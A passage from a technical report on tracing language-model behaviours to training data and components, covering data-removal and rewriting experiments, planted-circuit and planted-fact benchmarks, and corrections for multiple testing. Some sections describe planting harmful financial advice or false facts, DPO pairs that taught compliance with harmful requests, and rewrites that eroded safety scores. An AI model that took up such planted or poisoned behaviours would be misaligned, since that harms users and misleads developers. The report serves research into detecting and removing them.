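One explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the behaviours through weak cues in nearly all the documents, so no subset matters much. The other is that the mid-trained model can already play an assistant that behaves this way, so any fine-tuning that gets it to act as an assistant also brings out the behaviours. Rosser and Lee lean towards the second explanation, though the coding runs are consistent with either.

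Other evidence distinguishes them better. The mid-training data already included Tülu 3, a collection of assistant dialogues that the developers later reworked for fine-tuning. When Rosser and Lee started the mid-trained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", or counted only its usable answers, most behaviours moved towards their fine-tuned levels, and some reached them. Neither step involves training, so fine-tuning can't have taught those behaviours. The result for bold text supports the same conclusion, because removing the markup left no direct examples in the fine-tuning data.

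Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to validate, but no method found the documents responsible. The word "Okay" left a clear gap between the mid-trained and fine-tuned models in validation, as it did in bold text and refusal. Rosser and Lee also cut off the fine-tuned model's replies just before a behaviour appeared and let both models continue. The mid-trained model went on to produce most of the behaviours, but not validation or refusal. Removing 10% of the documents reduced validation somewhat more when they started from the pretrained model than when they started from the mid-trained one. But retrained models that scored lower on a behaviour were often worse assistants in general, so even this result is hard to interpret.

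So elicitation better explains the generic habits, while validation remains unexplained. Its cause might be spread across many training examples, or the rankings might have missed it.

The study was so small that it could easily have missed a real advantage of five or ten points over random removal. If each answer counted as a yes or no, and about half showed the behaviour, the difference between two models tested on 100 questions would have a 95% margin of error of roughly 14 points. Using the same questions for both models narrows this margin, and variation between seeds widens it. The low-compute fine-tuning also produced a usable assistant's answer only 49% of the time, against 98% for the published model, so the scores partly measure the model's ability to converse. LoRA on a 1% sample may also elicit existing habits where full training on all the data would teach new ones, which would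 make removal look less effective than it is.

### Mislabelled preferences in OLMo 2

Removing the blamed data has worked in a full-sized training stage. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied OLMo 2, the previous model in the series, with direct preference optimisation (DPO) as the last training stage. In DPO, each example is a prompt with two responses, and training makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model almost always refused harmful requests. Afterwards, it complied with some of them if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

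Nobody had planted this behaviour. The developers had used GPT-4o to choose the better response in each of 378,341 pairs, and in some pairs the accepted response complied with a harmful request while the rejected one refused. To find such pairs, Xiao and Aranguri computed the average difference in activation between harmful and harmless responses to 150 prompts, and the difference between the two responses in each training pair. They ranked the pairs by how closely the direction of their difference matched that of the average. They then removed the top pairs, or swapped their accepted and rejected responses, and repeated the whole DPO stage. The table gives the share of harmful responses across 120 prompts, each sampled 100 times. With the original data, it was 7.63%.

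| Ranking method | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Gradient similarity | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| LLM judge of toxicity | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Activation direction | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |

Removing 3,000 pairs, under 1% of the data, halved the behaviour. The differences between the ranking methods are less certain than they appear in the table. The published confidence intervals cover only the choice of prompts, and removing random pairs gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, so gaps of a point or so may come from retraining. Swapping looks best, with a 78% reduction, but swapping random pairs also lowered the rate, to 4.96%, and the reduction relative to that control is about two thirds. Swapping also lowered accuracy on a set of maths problems from 72.5% to about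 68%, whichever pairs were swapped, whereas removal did not measurably lower it.

Xiao and Aranguri also removed every pair with a response from any of the four source models that were overrepresented among the top 3,000 pairs. The best version cut harmful responses to 1.17%. This drop is hard to credit to the choice of source models, because the activation ranking and the toxicity judge picked two sets of four with no model in common, and removing either set lowered the rate to about 3% or less. Xiao and Aranguri don't report a run that removes four randomly chosen source models, which would show how much of the drop comes from the selection.

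The result probably differs from OLMo 3's because of where the behaviour came from. This model hardly ever complied with harmful requests before DPO, so there was little existing compliance for DPO to elicit, and a recognisable kind of preference pair rewarded compliance directly. It may also matter that both successes, this one and refusal in OLMo 3, concern whether a model turns down harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about whether removal would work on a habit of tone or style.

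### Sequences that speed up a circuit

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, asked which training data produce a component of a model, rather than a behaviour. They studied Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, mainly their induction heads, which complete A B C A B with C. They adapted the influence function by replacing the query's loss with a measure of how strongly a head promotes the right token on repeated random sequences, and by restricting the calculation to that head's weights.

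In the smallest model, Chen and colleagues scored all 1,024,000 sequences from the thousand training steps in which the head forms, and selected the top 100,000. When they blocked the selected sequences from updating the weights, the head formed later or more weakly. Duplicating the sequences made it form sooner. Blocking or duplicating random sequences had almost no effect. Many of the selected sequences were repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML or strings of junk, so they also tried duplicating other sequences matched for subject area, predictability and repeated word pairs and triples. These had less effect than the selected ones, so simple repetition does not fully explain the effect of the selected sequences.

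Adding artificial sequences with the same patterns raised the head's score at the end of the period from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest model and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest, gains of 12% and 10%.

But the models ended up with similar heads whether Chen and colleagues removed the selected sequences or duplicated them. The head continued to develop even when they blocked a random 95% of the sequences. An experimenter would be right to call the selected data necessary if they measured the head halfway through its formation, but not if they measured it at the end of training. The estimand for a removal test therefore has to include when in training the measurement takes place.

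Components can also hide an effect of the data. In the largest model, one head lost 0.26 of its induction score after an intervention while others became stronger, much as later heads compensate for an ablation. Anyone who tracked only that head would have overestimated the data's effect on the model.

### Rewriting instead of removing

Even though influential examples are so easy to replace, editing them might still be a good way to change what the model learns. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. From 64,000 fine-tuning examples, they used EK-FAC to select the 1,600 predicted to most encourage abstention and the 1,600 predicted to most discourage it. They then removed each set, doubled its weight, or kept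 its prompts but replaced the responses. After each change, they retrained the model with the examples in the same order.

Removing the examples or doubling their weight had small, erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and did not reliably work better than doing the same to random examples. Replacing the responses with polite refusals to answer had a much larger effect. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

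| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Encouraging" examples rewritten | "Discouraging" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The effect generally grew as Luo and colleagues rewrote more examples, from 800 to 1,600 to 3,200, but there was no such trend when they removed examples instead. The models also became somewhat too cautious. In the larger OLMo 2, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 71% or 68%, depending on the set.

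This is useful to a developer who wants to change a behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the original examples caused the behaviour, because rewriting removes 1,600 old responses and also adds 1,600 new ones that teach abstention directly. The comparison with random examples shows that the ranking finds prompts where new responses have a large effect. Luo and colleagues make the same distinction, and say that rewriting does not test an influence score's prediction.

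Sometimes the new responses cause most of the change, whichever examples they are put in. In an experiment on harmful requests, Luo and colleagues replaced responses in the larger OLMo 2's training data with statements of willingness to comply. On one safety benchmark, the score fell from 0.79 to 0.33 when they changed the "encouraging" examples and to 0.35 when they changed random ones, so the ranking added almost nothing. The ranking mattered more on another benchmark, where the score fell from 0.84 to 0.42 with the "encouraging" examples and to 0.63 with random ones.

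Removing the same examples barely changed either score. This seems to conflict with Rosser and Lee's finding that refusal can be removed, but Luo and colleagues removed 2.5% of the examples instead of 10% or more, and chose them with EK-FAC, the weakest method in the positive control.

### When removal is a fair test

Removing a set of data measures what it adds when everything else is kept, including what the model learned in earlier stages. This is the right quantity for a developer who wants to get rid of a behaviour. A null result shows that removing the set won't help, but it is much weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from.

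Before deleting the dialogues, the company could check whether the behaviour has other sources. If the model already validates distressed users before fine-tuning when someone writes the start of its reply, the dialogues did not create the behaviour, and removing them can only show whether they make it more frequent. If fine-tuning on unrelated data also produces validation, removing the dialogues will probably not stop it, even if they would have been enough to teach it. A fair test needs a starting model without the behaviour, remaining data that do not produce it, and a data selection method that has found a cause of similar size elsewhere.

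Adding the dialogues back to data that do not produce validation then supplies the other half of the evidence. Assuming that both experiments include matched random controls and enough seeds, there are four possible outcomes:

| Removing the dialogues | Adding them to data that lack the behaviour | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Validation falls | Validation appears | The dialogues drive the behaviour in this training set-up |
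| No change | Validation appears | The dialogues can teach it, but something else can too |
| Validation falls | No change | The dialogues work only together with other data |
| No change | No change | The claim has no support |

Refusal in OLMo 3 belongs in the first row. Rosser and Lee could not run the second experiment on the habits that emerged from coding data alone, because they had no fine-tuning set that didn't produce those habits. Validation was weaker after the coding run, so adding documents back could still show whether any of them teach validation.

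## How are the tests checked on models where the answer is known?

In the OLMo 3 study, Rosser and Lee could tell which ranking methods worked because they had put the harmful financial advice into the mixture themselves. Researchers can check most attribution methods this way. They plant a mechanism in a network, or an effect in its training data, then run the method and measure how much of the planted mechanism or effect it finds.

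Suppose 10 of a network's 1,000 components carry out a planted task, and a method picks out 12 components, including 8 of those 10. Its recall, the share of planted components that it found, is 8/10. Its precision, the share of its picks that are right, is 8/12. Nobody can calculate either figure for an ordinary model, because nobody knows which of its components carry out the task.

### Networks with a known circuit

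Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind released in 2023, translates a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers therefore know where each step happens, but the weights are much tidier than those that training produces. InterpBench (2024) uses trained networks. During training, its developers swapped activations between inputs and penalised the network whenever its output differed from the intended circuit's.

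For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained one such network to do the name-choosing task with a circuit they had specified. They score a method by the chance that it ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it, so guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Even with a score of 0.8, if there are 1,000 connections outside the circuit, an average of 200 of them rank above each true one.

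The benchmark's other four models are ordinary language models with no known circuit, so Mueller and colleagues measure how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when they replace all activations outside it with those from another input. Their score, f, is the logit difference normalised in the same way as recovery in activation patching, so it is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for a circuit that matches the full model. They calculate f for circuits of many sizes and average its distance from 1, so the average is 0 for a method whose circuits always match the full model. A low average doesn't show the method found the right circuit, since many circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, as in the XOR networks.

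The table gives both kinds of score for the name-choosing task, taken from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, and the integrated versions average the gradient over several intermediate points.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 (lower) | Gemma 2 (lower) | Llama 3.1 (lower) |
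|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP, values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP, integrated over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| EAP, integrated over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Integrating over activations does well on both tests, but the ranking of the other methods differs between them. EAP with average values is the worst of the four on every ordinary model, yet it beats two of the others at finding the planted circuit. This may be because the distance measure fills in values from another input, which favours methods that estimate the effect of exactly that change. Another possible reason is that there is only one planted circuit, so a gap of 0.07 may not recur in a second one.

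More elaborate methods don't always do better. On three sets of multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, plain EAP with values from another input did at least as well as every alternative that Arad and colleagues list. One method submitted to the shared task discards connections whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the data. It matched or nearly matched the best earlier distances on name-choosing, but on one of the Llama question sets its distance was 0.45, against 0.09 for plain EAP.

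Another submission averages the scores of four methods. On GPT-2 small, this raised a second measure, the average of f itself, from 2.30 to 2.43. An average above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, because they leave out components that work against it. Such circuits are useful for finding what helps the model, but they describe what the model does poorly. The shared task's results give no planted-circuit score for any submitted method, so they don't show whether the gains come from finding the right connections more often.

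### Benchmarks with labelled concepts

MIB also uses interchange interventions to test whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. Directions found by DAS did best. SAE features did no better than individual neurons, a much simpler baseline.

One of the tasks comes from RAVEL, a dataset about separating an entity's attributes. Paris, for example, has a country, a continent and a language, and each prompt, such as "Paris is on the continent of", tests one of these. A good method can change the model's answer about one attribute without changing its answers about the others. AxBench, another benchmark with labelled concepts, tests whether methods can detect a concept in text and steer a model towards it. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered models better than SAE features did, as Bhalla and colleagues also found.

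In these tests the researchers know what the input means, but not how the model stores it. If no method can change the continent the model assigns to a city without also changing the language, the methods may be poor, or the model may not store the two separately. Researchers can therefore use the scores to rank methods, but not to measure how often a method misses something that is in the model.

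In the shared task, one team improved on the earlier results for this part of MIB by using non-linear maps from activations to variables. The gain may come from the map rather than the model, because Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible map can align an algorithm even with a random network. Testing the method on a model with a planted variable would help to settle this.

### A near-perfect match that never fires

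Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, planted features instead of a circuit. A small network learned to compress 32 features into 8 numbers and reconstruct them. It kept 22 of the features and dropped the rest. Bal trained SAEs on the 8 numbers and matched each of the 22 planted features with the SAE feature closest to it in direction.

Bal measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Bal ignored the sign, as researchers often do, and counted a planted feature as recovered if the similarity was at least 0.90. To test each match causally, Bal gave the network inputs containing only the planted feature and ablated the matching SAE feature.

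According to the abstract, up to 77% of recovered features were inert in a deliberately degraded SAE, compared with 9% in a well-trained one. An inert SAE feature never became active when the planted feature was present, so ablating it changed nothing. But the 77% is 17 of all 22 matches, and Bal identifies only one of those 17 as having passed the 0.90 threshold. In a more tightly controlled repeat, 3 of 18 recovered features (17%) were inert in the degraded SAE and 2 of 22 (9%) in the well-trained one. These counts are too small to show that the two SAEs differ.

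The inert matches in the repeat had cosine similarities between 0.986 and 0.9998. A match this close can still be inert because cosine similarity compares only the directions that the SAE uses to rebuild the activation. A separate set of weights decides which features are active.

All five inert matches came from pairs of planted features that the network stored in opposite directions. Suppose the network represents feature 1 as v and feature 8 as −v, where v has length 1. The SAE learns a single feature with direction v, which matches both if we ignore the sign. But this SAE's features can't have negative activations, so on an activation h the feature takes the value max(0, v·h):

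| Planted feature present | h | v·h | SAE feature's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | v | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 8 | −v | −1 | 0 |

Ablation has no effect in the second row because the value is already zero. Steering still works, because an experimenter can force the value to −1, which adds −v and makes the network output feature 8. In Bal's test, this moved feature 8 by 310 times as much as it moved the average other feature, so the direction does have a causal effect. A developer could steer with this SAE feature but could not use its activation to monitor for feature 8.

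Keeping the sign of the cosine similarity would have revealed all five cases before any intervention. It would not reveal another kind of inert match, which Bal thinks caused most of the 17 failures in the first run. These SAEs keep only a fixed number of the most active features on each input, and a feature with a good direction may never be among them. Checking whether the feature is ever active on relevant inputs detects both kinds and takes very little compute.

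Bal also tested an SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, with a looser threshold of 0.5 because each concept's true direction had to be estimated from prompts. Seven concepts passed, and one of those was inert. One in seven is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%, so we still know very little about how common the problem is in language models.

### False facts planted in the training data

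In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for TDA methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) planted false facts by changing answers in a set of short factual examples. For instance, they changed "Italy" to "Canada" in half of the examples whose answer was "Italy", including one about where the cheese caciocavallo was created. They made 20 such swaps and mixed in 3,000 unrelated facts, for a total of 5,473 examples.

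Llama 3.1 8B then gave the planted answer to 43.6% of held-out questions, compared with 1.9% without the planted facts. For each question where the model consistently gave the planted answer, the TDA methods had to find the altered examples. Jiao and colleagues also removed each method's top 10 examples for each swap, retrained the model and asked the questions again.

| Ranking method (Llama 3.1 8B) | Altered examples found in the top 50 | Planted answers after removal and retraining |
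|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BM25) | 31.3% | 27.3% |
| Similar activations | 62.5% | 20.2% |
| Gradients, dot product | 22.6% | 32.5% |
| Gradients, cosine similarity | 62.6% | 1.0% |
| LESS, an adapted gradient method | 49.1% | 23.0% |

Activation similarity and gradient similarity found the same share of the altered examples, but removing the examples that gradient similarity ranked highest eliminated far more of the false answers. A method can therefore find planted examples without finding the ones that contribute most to the false answers. The gap between the methods was narrower in smaller models, at 28.3% against 10.2% in Llama 3.2 1B and 13.3% against 12.7% in Pythia 1B, so the 1.0% result may have been unusually lucky.

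The experiment has no run that removes random examples. The researchers chose questions that the original model always answered with the planted fact, and a model retrained on all the data would probably answer some of them correctly instead. Without that run, we can compare the methods with one another but can't tell how much of each drop is due to the removal.

Changing the answers made the test harder for methods that match words. On an earlier benchmark of true facts, word overlap found 86.6% of the supporting examples for Llama 3.1 8B, while gradient similarity found 25.7%. Those examples shared so much wording with the questions that a search engine could find them.

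No method was best at every task in DATE-LM. In one task, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe dialogues among 10,000 harmless ones and scored each method's ranking of the dialogues on a scale where 1 is perfect. With Llama 3.1 8B, activation similarity scored 0.989. Its score fell to 0.585 when they added about a hundred dialogues in which the assistant refused a harmful request. These look like the unsafe dialogues but should make a model safer. The score of Wildguard, a safety classifier that doesn't estimate influence, only fell from 0.827 to 0.817.

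Simple baselines also did well at choosing data to train on. After the longer of two training periods, training on text chosen by a classifier that rates how educational a text is gave an average accuracy of 50.6%, compared with 50.3% for gradient similarity and 49.8% for random selection. Gradient similarity used about ten times as much computing power.

### Articles with a known source

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) had language models write FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist, then continued training nine language models on it. Since the models' earlier training data can't have included these subjects, an accurate answer about one of them should come from FakeWiki. The test is whether a method ranks the right article, or a paraphrase of it, among its top 10 candidates.

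FakeWiki also includes decoys that keep an article's subject and much of its wording but delete or change the facts needed for the answer. The best of eleven text-search methods succeeded an average of 55.7% of the time on plain questions and 12.0% on indirect ones. A ranker that Li and colleagues trained on answers with known sources reached 77.2% on plain questions and 17.7% on indirect ones. Across all five styles of question, the ranker averaged 52.2%, compared with 37.3% for the best search method. A developer with an ordinary corpus would not have answers with known sources to train a ranker on.

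FakeWiki has planted sources, but it does not measure their effects by removing them and retraining the model. A model might guess an answer, or learn it from a paraphrase, in which case deleting the original article would change nothing. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is not definitive evidence of cause. A high score shows that a method can find a document that supports the answer. That may be what someone investigating copyright needs, but the company would need more evidence before deleting its dialogues.

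### Are planted effects too easy to find?

When researchers plant the answer in a model, they can measure a test's true error rate, but only for planted cases. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give a reason to doubt that this rate applies to natural behaviours. They studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' activations.

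This difference revealed the training topic, even though the texts were unrelated to it. When Minder and colleagues translated the difference into tokens for the model trained on baking facts, the top results included "Culinary". They gave these results to a language model and asked it to identify what each model had been trained on. It identified the broad topic for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with each. Without the activation results, it identified 39%, even with fifty exchanges. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

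The likely cause is overfitting. When every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. In three models, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the activation along this difference with the original model's value. All three then predicted the fine-tuning data less well, and two predicted ordinary text better.

A method could therefore do well on a planted model by detecting a topic that is always present, while a natural behaviour may not have such a topic. FakeWiki may have this weakness, because its models were trained only on invented articles and variants of them. Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduces this problem. Adding one unrelated text for every ten narrow ones made the traces much weaker, and with equal amounts the language model could no longer reliably identify the topic. However, the models also learned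 the planted facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

The usual reply is that there is little reason to trust a method on a hard case if it fails on an easy one. This is a good argument for planted tests, and it makes a failure more informative than a success, but it assumes that the planted case is easier for the method being tested. Bal's network had to fit 22 features into 8 dimensions, which encourages the opposite pairs that caused the inert matches. A language model has thousands of dimensions and many more features, so such pairs could be rarer or more common there. Planted circuits don't look especially easy either, since the best score in the table above was 0.81.

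Researchers can deal with part of the objection by making planted effects harder to find. For example, before relying on a method that traces the behaviour to the 3,000 dialogues, the company could plant a different habit, such as suggesting a walk to anyone who mentions insomnia. It could put the habit in 3,000 dialogues on varied subjects, then in 300, then in 30, and include decoys that mention walks without recommending them. It would need to plant many habits at each size, because finding 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from 68% to 99%. If the method usually finds habits planted in 300 dialogues but misses those planted in 30, then a few dozen documents could still be influential even if the method finds no source for validation.

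## How does searching among many candidates produce false findings?

Unlike a planted test, an ordinary search may have nothing to find, but a search through thousands of candidates will still turn up some that look important. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features and none of them affects validation. A researcher switches off each feature in turn and calculates a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the measured one if the feature has no effect. If she counts every p-value below 0.05 as a finding, she should expect 16,384 × 0.05, or about 819, false findings.

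Most of her findings can be false even when some of the features have real effects. If 100 of the features do affect validation and her test detects 80% of them, she gets 80 true findings and about 814 false ones (5% of the other 16,284), so about 91% of her findings are wrong.

### The winner's curse

Researchers who test hundreds of features usually report the one with the largest measured effect, and that measurement tends to be too large. Suppose 1,000 features have no effect, and the noise in each estimate is independent and normally distributed with the same standard error, which is the typical size of the error from testing a limited number of messages. The largest estimate is then about 3.2 standard errors above zero on average. If the standard error is 2 percentage points, the feature with that estimate appears to change validation by about 6.5 points. Its ordinary 95% confidence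 interval runs from 2.6 to 10.4, which excludes zero even though the feature has no effect.

The same bias occurs when the candidates do have effects. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a paper on choosing the best treatment after an experiment, derive it from a general inequality. If μ̂₁ and μ̂₂ are unbiased estimates of the true effects μ₁ and μ₂, then

average of max(μ̂₁, μ̂₂) ≥ max(μ₁, μ₂)

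because a candidate is more likely to come first when its noise happens to be positive. Suppose feature A has a true effect of 6 points and feature B one of 5, but the experiment measures 5 for A and 9 for B. The researcher picks B. Her estimate is 4 points above B's own effect and 3 points above the effect of the best feature, A. The difference between these two errors, 1 point, is what she loses by choosing B instead of A. For a causal claim about B, the relevant error is the 4 points. A developer who only wants the most effective feature to suppress cares about the 1 point, and the remedies for the two problems can conflict.

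Searching also makes ordinary confidence intervals less reliable. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated a search and put an ordinary 90% interval around the winning candidate's estimate. The interval contained that candidate's true value in under 1% of datasets when no candidate had any effect, in 78% when effects were moderate, and in 89% when they were strong. The problem is therefore mild when one candidate is far ahead of the rest, since it would win whatever the noise, and severe when effects are weak or absent.

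### Splitting the sample

The bias arises because the researcher uses the same messages to choose the feature and to measure its effect, which statisticians call double dipping. With sample splitting, the researcher randomly splits the messages in half, uses one half to pick the feature and measures its effect on the other. Luck in the first half doesn't affect the second, so the new estimate is right on average and an ordinary confidence interval around it is valid.

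Splitting the data makes both the search and the measurement less precise. If testing a feature on 400 messages gives a standard error of 2 points, testing it on 200 raises the standard error by a factor of √2, to 2.8 points. The last row of the table assumes that one of the 1,000 features has a true effect of 8 points.

| | 400 messages for both steps | 200 to choose, 200 to measure |
|---|---|---|
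| Winner's average estimate if no feature has an effect | 6.5 points | 0 points |
| 95% margin of error | ±3.9 points | ±5.5 points |
| Chance that the one real feature wins | 76% | 35% |

With the split, the researcher gets an honest answer about the wrong feature nearly two times in three.

Several methods try to avoid this loss. One uses all the data for both steps and corrects the winner's interval for having been selected. Neufeld and colleagues explain that this works well when there is a clear winner but gives extremely wide intervals when the runner-up is close. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding randomness to the choice instead. The method picks a set of candidates with probability proportional to exp(total score / temperature), so the highest scorers usually win but not always. Because the researcher knows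 these probabilities, she can correct for them without setting data aside. In a simulation with normally distributed estimates, the method chose almost as well as picking the top scorers outright and far better than splitting the data. Its intervals were valid, and those of the older correction were about six times as long.

Most researchers who study components have the simpler option of writing more prompts and running the model again. The new prompts have to use different sentence templates. If both halves of a dataset come from the same few templates, a feature that responds to a quirk of one template can score best on the first half and pass the test on the second.

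Fresh data cost far more for claims about training data. Suppose the company divides its fine-tuning data into 50 slices and retrains once without each of them, and that changing the seed shifts the validation rate with a standard deviation of 4 points. Even if no slice matters, the largest fall will average about 9 points. There is nothing to split here, because the company has only one run for each slice. It has to retrain with new seeds, but only without the winning slice and, for comparison, on the full data. (Designs that combine a cheap search with an expensive confirmation are the subject of the next section.)

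### The same error with a single candidate

A researcher can search without noticing it, by varying the analysis instead of the feature. Suppose she tests one concept by steering and tries four layers, three strengths and two metrics, for a total of 24 analyses. If the analyses were independent and steering had no effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Analyses of the same replies overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is well above 5%. Choosing the prompts after seeing which ones work also raises the chance of a false finding. Zhang and Nanda found that using a different corruption or metric changed which components looked important.

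A researcher can't correct for the number of analyses she tried if she didn't record it. She can still test a finding on held-out data if she fixes the whole analysis before looking at them. Neufeld and colleagues count this among the main advantages of splitting the data, because she can explore the first half as informally as she likes.

Labelling a feature from its top-activating examples is another kind of selection. Suppose the "emotional validation" feature is active on 50,000 of a million texts, and the 20 with the highest activations all comfort someone. In a random sample of 200 from the 50,000, perhaps only 40 comfort someone, and the rest are customer-service apologies and horoscopes. A label based on the top 20 would then misdescribe what the feature usually responds to. Reading examples from the whole range of activations, and some texts where the feature is inactive, tests the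 label more fairly.

Researchers can also produce false findings by stopping an experiment once the result is significant. Suppose a researcher tests a feature with no effect, checks the p-value after each of ten equal batches of messages, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. Her chance of a false finding is about 19%, compared with 5% if she checked only once, at the end. With five checks it is about 14%. If she keeps adding batches and checking indefinitely, she will eventually get a significant result.

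A team that steers with 40 features that have no effect on the behaviour should expect two significant results at the 5% level by chance. If it publishes those two without mentioning the other 38, readers can't properly correct for the number of features tested.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The best-known warning about uncorrected searches comes from neuroscience. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal significantly predicted the emotional content. These false findings arose because the analysis tested a great many small volumes of brain without correcting for the number of tests.

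The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The chance of even one false finding is then at most 5%, however the tests are related. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has a different aim, which is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. To keep it at 5% with m tests, the researcher does the following:

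1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank k with 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the largest rank at which the p-value is no higher than this limit, and report every candidate up to that rank.

The table applies both to ten features. The four that it omits have p-values above 0.2.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
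| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 |

Without a correction, all six would count as findings. Bonferroni keeps the top two, and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the top four. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the third feature, even though its p-value is slightly above its own limit, because the fourth feature's p-value is below its limit.

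Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search whose findings will be tested further, where a few false leads do little harm. Its guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. If the m features may be related in arbitrary ways, the researcher has to divide the limits by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, which is about 10 for 16,384 features. Bonferroni suits a short list of final claims. For 16,384 features its limit is about 0.000003, which requires an estimate 4.7 standard errors from zero, compared with 2 for a single test. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting a given effect takes only about four times as many messages as a single test would.

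Neither correction fully fixes the winner's estimate. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a search in which one candidate had a true effect of 4 standard errors and the others had none. Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals contained the winner's true effect 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time in datasets where a candidate with no effect won. A researcher who picks the wrong feature is therefore also more likely to get an interval that excludes its true effect.

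### Knockoffs for SAE features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used another method of limiting false discoveries, called Model-X knockoffs. For every feature, the researcher generates an artificial copy, the knockoff, which has the same pattern of correlations with the other features but which she creates without looking at the labels. She then fits one model that predicts the labels from the originals and the knockoffs together, and gives each feature j the score

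Wⱼ = |weight on the original| − |weight on the knockoff|

If a feature adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide, the original and its copy are interchangeable, so Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with scores of −t or below is therefore an estimate of how many useless features have scores of t or above. The researcher reports all features that score at least t, using the smallest t for which

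(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ target rate

Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews with positive or negative labels. He kept the 512 features with the highest average activation out of the 32,768 in an SAE for one layer. He chose them without using the labels, so the choice doesn't bias the test. With a target rate of 10%, the method selected 129 features at t = 0.158. The rule allows this only if no more than 11 features scored −0.158 or below, since (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3%.

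The 10% limit is guaranteed only on average over repetitions of the analysis, so more than 10% of the 129 selected features may be false, although the paper says researchers can report that at most 10% are. The guarantee also requires knockoffs that imitate the distribution of the features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but SAE features are never negative and often zero. One of his top ten features was active on only 5% of the sentences, a pattern that no normal distribution resembles.

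Some of the supporting evidence is itself double dipping. Enkhbayar reports that the selected features' average score was 5.4 times the typical size of the rejected features' scores, and treats a ratio of 2 or 3 as the usual standard for a meaningful separation. But he selected the features by those same scores, so some gap is inevitable. Selecting the top quarter of scores drawn from pure normal noise already gives a ratio of about 2. He also concludes that the other 75% of the features carry no relevant signal, but missing a threshold is not evidence that a feature has no signal.

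Even perfect knockoffs would only control false associations between features and a label. The label here describes the review, and the experiment never changes the model. The search is careful, but it finds only associations, the first rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. Each selected feature still has to be tested by ablation or patching to see whether it affects the model's behaviour.

### Networks with random weights

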